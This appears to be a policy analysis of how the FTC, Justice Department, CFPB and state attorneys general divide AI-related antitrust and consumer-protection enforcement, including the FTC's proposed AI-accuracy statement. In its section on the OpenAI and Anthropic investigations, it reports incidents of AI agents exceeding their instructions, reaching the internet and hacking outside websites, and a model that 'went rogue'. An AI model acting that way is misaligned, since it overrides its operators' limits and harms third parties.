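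Each agency has kept the companies it received in 2024, but those companies have since become more entangled. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, so an inquiry into Nvidia's stakes leads the Justice Department to a company assigned to the FTC. The agencies are also splitting the new problem of acqui-hires. The FTC has Microsoft's deal with Inflection and the Justice Department has Nvidia's with Groq, although both deals raise the question of whether a license combined with hiring is an acquisition. If the agencies answer it differently, the rule for an AI start-up will depend on which company is hiring its staff.

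### Whether the US needs two antitrust agencies

Supporters of the FTC used to answer complaints about duplication by pointing to its independence. LexBlog's *Part 3 one agency one antitrust enforcer* (2026) observes that this argument is no longer available after *Trump v. Slaughter*, and that the case for the FTC now rests on its special powers and expertise.

One of those powers, holding merger trials before its own administrative judge, is becoming less important. The FTC used to ask a federal judge to pause a merger and then hold the full trial in-house, while the Justice Department has to win its whole case in federal court. Earlier in 2026 Ferguson announced that the FTC would also challenge mergers only in federal court. Fortes (2026), in *Slaughter ruling, Ferguson move narrow US FTC, DOJ merger differences*, concludes that the agencies look more alike than they have in decades.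 Ferguson warned companies in September that resisting the change could make "your life more difficult", according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

The change makes merger review fairer, since a company's procedural rights now depend less on which agency gets the case. But the in-house route had some value. At the August conference, Kovacic cited the FTC's decision that Illumina's purchase of Grail harmed future competition. Many in the industry expected the Fifth Circuit to reject it, but the court largely accepted the FTC's findings, as the American Antitrust Institute recorded. Competition in AI also often concerns products that do not exist yet, and a specialist tribunal may be more willing than a generalist judge to work through predictions about them.

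In September 2026, Ferguson defended the FTC's antitrust role despite the *Slaughter* ruling, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. In his earlier speech about the FTC's origins, he called consumer protection, "no less than antitrust", an effective tool against corporate misconduct. Having both tools lets the FTC choose the one that suits the case.

The main proposal for a merger is U.S. Congress' *One Agency Act* (2025), which would move the FTC's antitrust cases, staff, files and funding to the Justice Department over at least a year. A sponsor's summary of an earlier version, Office of Rep. Mike Johnson's *The One Agency Act*, stresses that the move would eliminate clearance and its delays. The bill would also give the attorney general a power much like the FTC's 6(b) orders, but limited to competition. It would not give the department the FTC's separate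 authority over "unfair methods of competition", which some lawyers think reaches further than the older antitrust laws.

Braden (2026), in *Quo Vadis—Federal Trade Commission?*, supports the bill. She is a retired judge who worked at both agencies, and she argues that antitrust enforcers dealing with fast-changing international markets need the credibility that comes with the president's backing. She expects the FTC's consumer protection staff to move to the Justice Department too, but the bill would transfer only the Bureau of Competition and the economists who work on antitrust, leaving the FTC as a consumer protection agency.

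Steptoe asks why Congress should not make the FTC the surviving antitrust agency if it has the better tools. The One Agency Act would give that role to the Justice Department. The House Judiciary Committee added the Act to a budget package in 2025 but removed it days later because senators doubted that it met the rules for budget bills. The current version will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

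Under the bill, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI would all face the same antitrust enforcer, which would avoid conflicting decisions about deals like Groq and Inflection. But the FTC can now examine OpenAI's effects on both competitors and consumers, and the bill would split that work between two agencies. The same facts can matter to both. For instance, a chatbot company's collection of personal data may mislead its users and also give it an advantage that rivals cannot match. The argument for combining antitrust enforcement in one agency is therefore stronger for chips and cloud computing than for chatbots.

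### A division fixed by statute

Congress can also divide the work itself, as it did in the Take It Down Act. Federal prosecutors pursue people who publish nonconsensual sexual images, and the FTC enforces the 48-hour removal requirement for platforms. Neither needs clearance from the other. In April 2026 the FTC told senators it was building a website for complaints about platforms that fail to comply, with safeguards for sensitive material victims might submit.

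This division of work succeeds because the Justice Department and the FTC pursue different defendants and need different kinds of proof. A prosecutor must show what a person knew and intended, while the FTC mainly has to show what the platform did after it received a victim's request. Antitrust work can't be divided as clearly, since both agencies would ask the same questions about an AI merger. The drawback of a fixed division is that neither agency can step in if the other does too little. The FTC cannot prosecute the person who made a deepfake, and the Antitrust Division's prosecutors have no role in these cases.

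The FTC must still involve the Justice Department in some of its own cases. When the FTC wants civil penalties from a platform, it must usually offer the case to the department first, and may sue on its own if the department declines. The department also brings cases for the FTC against companies that fail to report a merger. If the FTC decided that Microsoft should have reported the Inflection deal, it would probably need the department's help to seek a fine.

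### Lenders, banks and the CFPB

The FTC's boundary with the CFPB depends partly on what kind of company is using AI. Section 5 exempts banks, so the FTC can use it to challenge a lending model only if the lender isn't a bank. The CFPB can also sue nonbank lenders under its own law.

| Company using AI | FTC | CFPB |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with more than $10 billion in assets | No authority under Section 5 | Can examine it and bring cases |
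| Smaller bank | No authority under Section 5 | Writes the rules; banking regulators do most of the examining |
| Online lender that is not a bank | Can investigate and sue | Can sue; can examine mortgage, payday and private student lenders, and some others |
| Credit bureau or tenant-screening company | Can investigate and sue | Can sue; can examine the larger credit bureaus |
| Car dealer | Can investigate and sue | No authority over most dealers |

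Two shared laws matter most for AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific main reasons, even if the lender says its model is too complex to explain. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell reports on people to follow reasonable procedures to make those reports as accurate as possible. In 2010, Congress moved most of the power to write rules under such laws to the CFPB, but Braden notes that the FTC shares enforcement of both. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division also enforces the credit discrimination law.

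Congress told the FTC and the CFPB to agree on how to coordinate their cases against companies other than banks. They signed an agreement in 2012 and renewed it in 2015 and 2019. Each tells the other about planned investigations and lawsuits where it can, and they share consumer complaints. While one agency's lawsuit is pending, the other may not file a separate case against the same company for the same violation under the same law. The two can sue together, whereas clearance is meant to give each case to a single agency.

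In April 2023 the FTC and the CFPB issued a joint statement on automated systems with the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination laws. The four agencies said that existing law applies to decisions made by software, including AI, as it does to decisions made by people. They described three possible sources of discrimination: data that is unrepresentative or reflects past bias, models too opaque for anyone to check, and designers who misunderstand how people will use the system. The statement created no new duties, but the agencies warned companies that several of them might object to the same system, each under its own law.

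In October 2023, the FTC and the CFPB brought a joint case against the credit bureau TransUnion and its tenant-screening subsidiary, whose reports landlords use to decide whether to accept a renter. The agencies alleged that the subsidiary had not taken reasonable steps to keep errors out of its eviction records. Reports could count one eviction case several times, include sealed records or give the wrong outcome. The agencies also alleged that the companies had failed to tell renters which outside firms supplied the records. The companies settled for $15 million, with $11 million for consumers and a $4 million civil penalty. On the same day, the CFPB announced a separate $8 million order against TransUnion for failing to promptly process requests to freeze credit reports.

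The case concerned bad records in automated reports, not whether an AI model was biased. Bad records were easier to prove than bias and may harm just as many people. The case also shows why the FTC benefits from working with the CFPB. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC cannot use its main route to federal court to recover money for consumers, while the CFPB's statute expressly allows refunds.

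The CFPB has since withdrawn from much of this work. In 2025 its leaders tried to dismiss most of its roughly 1,700 employees, which led to a long court fight, and Congress cut the limit on its funding by nearly half. In an internal memo that April, the CFPB called for half as many examinations and a shift in attention from other financial companies back to banks. It also told staff to pursue intentional discrimination against identifiable victims and not to rely on statistics alone. In May it withdrew 67 guidance documents. In November it proposed to end liability under its credit discrimination rule for policies that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects.

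These changes particularly affect AI. A lending model rarely contains an instruction to reject people of a certain race, so investigators usually detect a problem by comparing the model's results across groups. A CFPB that gives little weight to such comparisons will miss most potential problems. Lenders must still give rejected applicants specific reasons, because the statute itself requires it. The CFPB can also still examine a large bank's model, but the bank now has less reason to expect examiners to test it for discrimination.

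The FTC does not appear to have filled the gap. It has no examiners and no Section 5 power over banks, and an April 2025 presidential order told both it and the CFPB to reconsider credit cases based on unequal effects. The FTC has continued to bring more traditional consumer finance cases. In its April 2026 testimony, it cited a case against a debt relief operation that allegedly impersonated banks and government agencies and mainly targeted older people. The FTC is well suited to stopping frauds like that, but a biased lending model may involve no lie, and the people it rejects may never learn that others with similar finances got the loan.

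## State attorneys general as partners and opponents

With the CFPB doing less, state attorneys general are now the FTC's most useful partners for returning money to consumers. Many of them are also fighting the FTC over which AI laws a state may enforce.

### Why the FTC and the states sue together

From the 1980s until 2021, the FTC won most of its refunds in fraud cases by going straight to a federal judge under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section lets the FTC ask for an injunction, which lower courts had taken to include an order to give money back. In *AMG Capital Management*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reading. An injunction orders someone to do something or stop doing it, and does not usually involve a payment.

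The FTC still has a slower route to refunds. It must first win a final order in its own administrative process, then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The *Intuit* ruling may also close this route for companies that can appeal to the Fifth Circuit.

A state can often get refunds and fines in a single lawsuit under its own consumer protection law. When it sues alongside the FTC, the state also gets help from FTC staff and an order that covers the company's conduct in other states.

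The case against Lindsay Automotive Group did not involve AI, but it shows how the FTC and a state can work together. In December 2024, the FTC and Maryland sued the group, which has dealerships in Maryland and Virginia. They alleged that it advertised low prices, refused to honor them and charged for extras that buyers had not agreed to. In a survey cited in the complaint, 68 percent of customers had paid for at least one extra that they did not want or that Lindsay falsely said was required. Under a settlement reached in April 2026, Lindsay must advertise the full price of a car and get buyers' consent before charging them. It must also pay refunds and a $3.1 million penalty to Maryland. According to the FTC, buyers who together paid more than $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds.

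Maryland handles the refunds because the FTC could not have won them itself. Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the FTC cannot restore the money under Section 5 even when the misconduct is "egregious". He thinks the Supreme Court read the statute correctly and wants Congress to amend the statute.

Relying on a state also limits who gets refunds. The Lindsay refunds go to people who bought or leased at the Maryland dealership and to Maryland residents who traveled to the Virginia ones. A Virginian who bought a car in Virginia apparently gets nothing, even if Lindsay deceived him in the same way. A chatbot has users in every state, so the FTC would need many states as co-plaintiffs to win refunds for every user.

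As of December 2026, the FTC and the states do not appear to have brought a joint case about an AI product. Their joint cases have mostly concerned more familiar frauds, such as an alleged tax debt relief scam that the FTC and Nevada took to court in 2025. The closest software case is an antitrust suit against RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords, but the Justice Department rather than the FTC brought it with a group of states.

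The FTC has brought many AI cases alone. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen between 2024 and May 2026 over "AI-washing" (false and exaggerated claims about AI). The thirteenth was against three marketing companies that sold an "Active Listening" tool, which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the tool did not exist and that the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. The companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000. Without a settlement, the FTC would have had to go through a slower legal process to get any money.

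Seven of the last eight AI-washing cases in the law firm's count involved claims made to other businesses. This may partly explain why no state joined them, since some state consumer protection laws cover only purchases for personal or household use. Chatbots that harm children or mislead ordinary users are a more natural subject for a joint case, but the FTC and the states have so far acted separately on those too.

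### Separate action against OpenAI and other chatbot companies

For its September 2025 study of companion chatbots, the FTC used 6(b) orders to ask seven companies about children's safety, how they make money from the time people spend with chatbots, and what they do with personal information from the conversations. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings.

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers is more serious, because it can lead to a lawsuit. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026. By then, several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation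 had started before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so that incident cannot have prompted it.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", while Anthropic made no reported statement.

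The marketing materials may matter most, because the FTC could bring a fairly ordinary deception case if a company told customers that its agents were safe while it knew of serious incidents. Without such a claim, the FTC would have to meet the harder unfairness test.

This may also explain the FTC's interest in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The FTC has not given a reason, but it plans to send demands to outside AI organizations later. AI companies sometimes cite outside tests as evidence that they take safety seriously, and the FTC would need the testers' findings to judge whether such claims were misleading. Treating an evaluator as a suspect would be harder to justify and could discourage others from testing models.

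Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report and fix rogue behavior immediately. The president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so it is hard to tell how much the investigation reflects the FTC's own judgment rather than White House policy.

The states were gathering evidence too, and subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, eight of them filed separate suits against the company, including Iowa and Montana, which have Republican attorneys general, and Arizona, which has a Democratic one. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The Arizona Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, emphasizes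 what the company told people about ChatGPT's safety. The suits also accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents" (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reported that the states are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. They have reason to think they can win a lot, since Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

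| | FTC chatbot study | FTC investigation | Eight state suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven, including OpenAI and Meta | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | OpenAI |
| Legal theory | None; a study under 6(b) | Possible unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 | Violations of state consumer protection laws |
| Main harm at issue | Effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers | Rogue agents, poor safeguards and possibly misleading claims | Harm to children and deception of adults |
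| Remedy sought | None | None yet | Penalties and court-ordered safeguards |
| Status in early December 2026 | No known report | No known lawsuit | No known ruling |

The eight states plainly coordinated with one another, but the shared date is the only public evidence that they coordinated with the FTC. Stanciuc reported both events without linking them, and the states and the FTC had each been working on their cases for months. They could still be helping each other privately, because the FTC Act lets the agency share confidential documents with state officials who agree to protect them and use them only for law enforcement.

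In a joint case, the FTC could seek an order covering ChatGPT's users nationwide, and the states could seek the penalties and refunds that the FTC cannot. But the FTC and the states would have to negotiate with OpenAI together and agree on what ChatGPT should do differently. Their dispute over state AI laws suggests that this might not be easy.

### The FTC's proposed policy statement

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The deadline was 90 days later, in March, according to Moriarty (2026), *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. On 1 July 2026, after a 2-0 vote, the FTC published a proposed policy statement about the accuracy of AI systems, and it took comments until the end of the month. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal in late August,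 and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

The FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out. The proposal applies the law of deception to the answers themselves. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Users reasonably expect an AI system to aim for the best and most accurate output it can produce, without an ideological slant, because companies present their systems that way.
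2. A state law may lead a developer to steer the system toward some other goal, such as avoiding liability for discrimination.
3. A developer that steers the system without telling users misleads them about something they care about, and so violates Section 5.

The FTC concludes that federal law may preempt the state law where the two conflict. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC objects to intentional steering toward an undisclosed objective, not to every wrong answer. In the proposal, the FTC treats "hallucinations", the false statements that models sometimes produce, as a limit of the technology.

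The main reply came from the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 colleagues, including Maryland's Anthony Brown, who had settled the Lindsay case with the FTC four months earlier. They agree that AI companies should answer for what they tell the public. But they argue that users can't expect unaltered output because there is none, since developers choose the training data and then train the model further to behave as they want. Many developers also stop their models from helping people make weapons or child sexual abuse material, and few users would feel cheated by that. The FTC itself accepts that developers must balance accuracy against other goals, such as clarity and brevity.

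The FTC's first premise therefore seems true of a company that advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly slants it, but it is much less convincing as a claim about every AI product. A business that buys hiring software, for example, presumably wants software it can legally use. The attorneys general point out that federal agencies have themselves punished companies over discriminatory software, including a tutoring company whose program rejected older job applicants. If adjusting such a program to obey Colorado law deceives its users, adjusting it to obey federal law should deceive them too.

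### Colorado's replacement law

The FTC's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state replaced in May 2026 with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. A common objection was that Colorado had already repealed the act (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), but the FTC says in its proposal that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

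The stronger objection is that the two versions of Colorado's AI law are very different. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) compares them in detail. The original, passed in 2024, would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Companies that used the systems would also have had to assess their likely effects and adopt a plan to manage the risks. The law never took effect. Industry opposed it, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and the Justice Department joined the challenge in April 2026.

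The new law drops all of those duties. A company must tell people before it uses automated technology to materially influence an important decision about them, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. If the decision goes against someone, that person can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to review the decision. The state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

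None of this directly requires developers to change an output. The FTC's remaining argument is that liability for discrimination puts "pressure" on them to do so. It may, but Colorado's discrimination laws already created similar pressure before the state passed any AI law. Much of the new act requires the kind of openness the FTC says it wants.

### Disclosure and preemption

The FTC accepts that a developer may be able to avoid deception by telling users its true aims. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a company must make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A vague line in the terms of service would presumably not be enough.

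This concession weakens the case for preemption. The FTC acknowledges that Congress did not expressly displace state law in the FTC Act, so a company would have to show an implied conflict, usually by showing that nobody can obey both laws or that the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. A developer can obey both if it can comply with Colorado's law and then tell its customers what it did. The FTC could still argue that such a law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, but Congress wrote Section 5 to stop companies from misleading people, and an honest disclosure serves that purpose.

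Disclosure might not work for every product. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes its Catholic outlook and promises to tell users the truth. The FTC might decide that the two messages confuse people. Fentonmiller objects more broadly that developers have a First Amendment right to shape what their models say, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. He compares the proposal to a 2004 complaint about Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced", which the FTC declined to pursue because it would have had to judge the news itself. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, but the FTC would face the same difficulty if it had to decide which answers were ideologically neutral.

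The attorneys general also argue that the FTC cannot preempt a state law by policy statement, and they are right that the statement would not do so on its own. The policy group TechFreedom (2026) made a similar point in March, before the proposal appeared, and noted that courts have long let state bans on deceptive practices stand beside the federal one. The FTC answers that any preemption would come from Section 5 itself. A court would have to decide whether Section 5 does preempt state law, and since 2024 federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

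The proposal can still affect companies before any court rules on it. Arnold & Porter advises developers to keep records showing that they changed a model's outputs for legitimate, disclosed reasons. A developer that is unsure which government will sue it may also make fewer changes to reduce discrimination. If Colorado sues, the developer can cite the FTC's view in its defense.

In principle, the same theory could apply to the safeguards the eight states want from OpenAI, because they would also change ChatGPT's answers to satisfy state law. The FTC is unlikely to use it against them, because parents hardly expect a chatbot to harm their children, and the president's December order excluded child safety laws from the preemption bill it directed officials to draft.

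### Republican attorneys general and Congress

No Republican signed the Massachusetts comment, and Republican attorneys general do not appear to have filed a joint comment of their own. But many of them oppose preemption in general. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia urged Congress in late 2025 not to block state AI laws. Republicans from Utah and New Hampshire helped lead that effort. In December, Utah and Tennessee joined a bipartisan group of 23 in opposing a similar plan by the Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, according to National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025).

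Republican attorneys general may have stayed silent on the FTC's proposal because it targets Colorado. They can want to keep their own states' AI laws without wanting to defend Colorado's, especially against a Republican president. But the legal argument would apply to Republican states too, since a future FTC could use Section 5 against a law that Democrats dislike.

On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately, citing recent incidents and possible threats to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026) sets out their two main conditions: Congress should leave state AI laws in place and let the states enforce the new federal rules alongside federal agencies.
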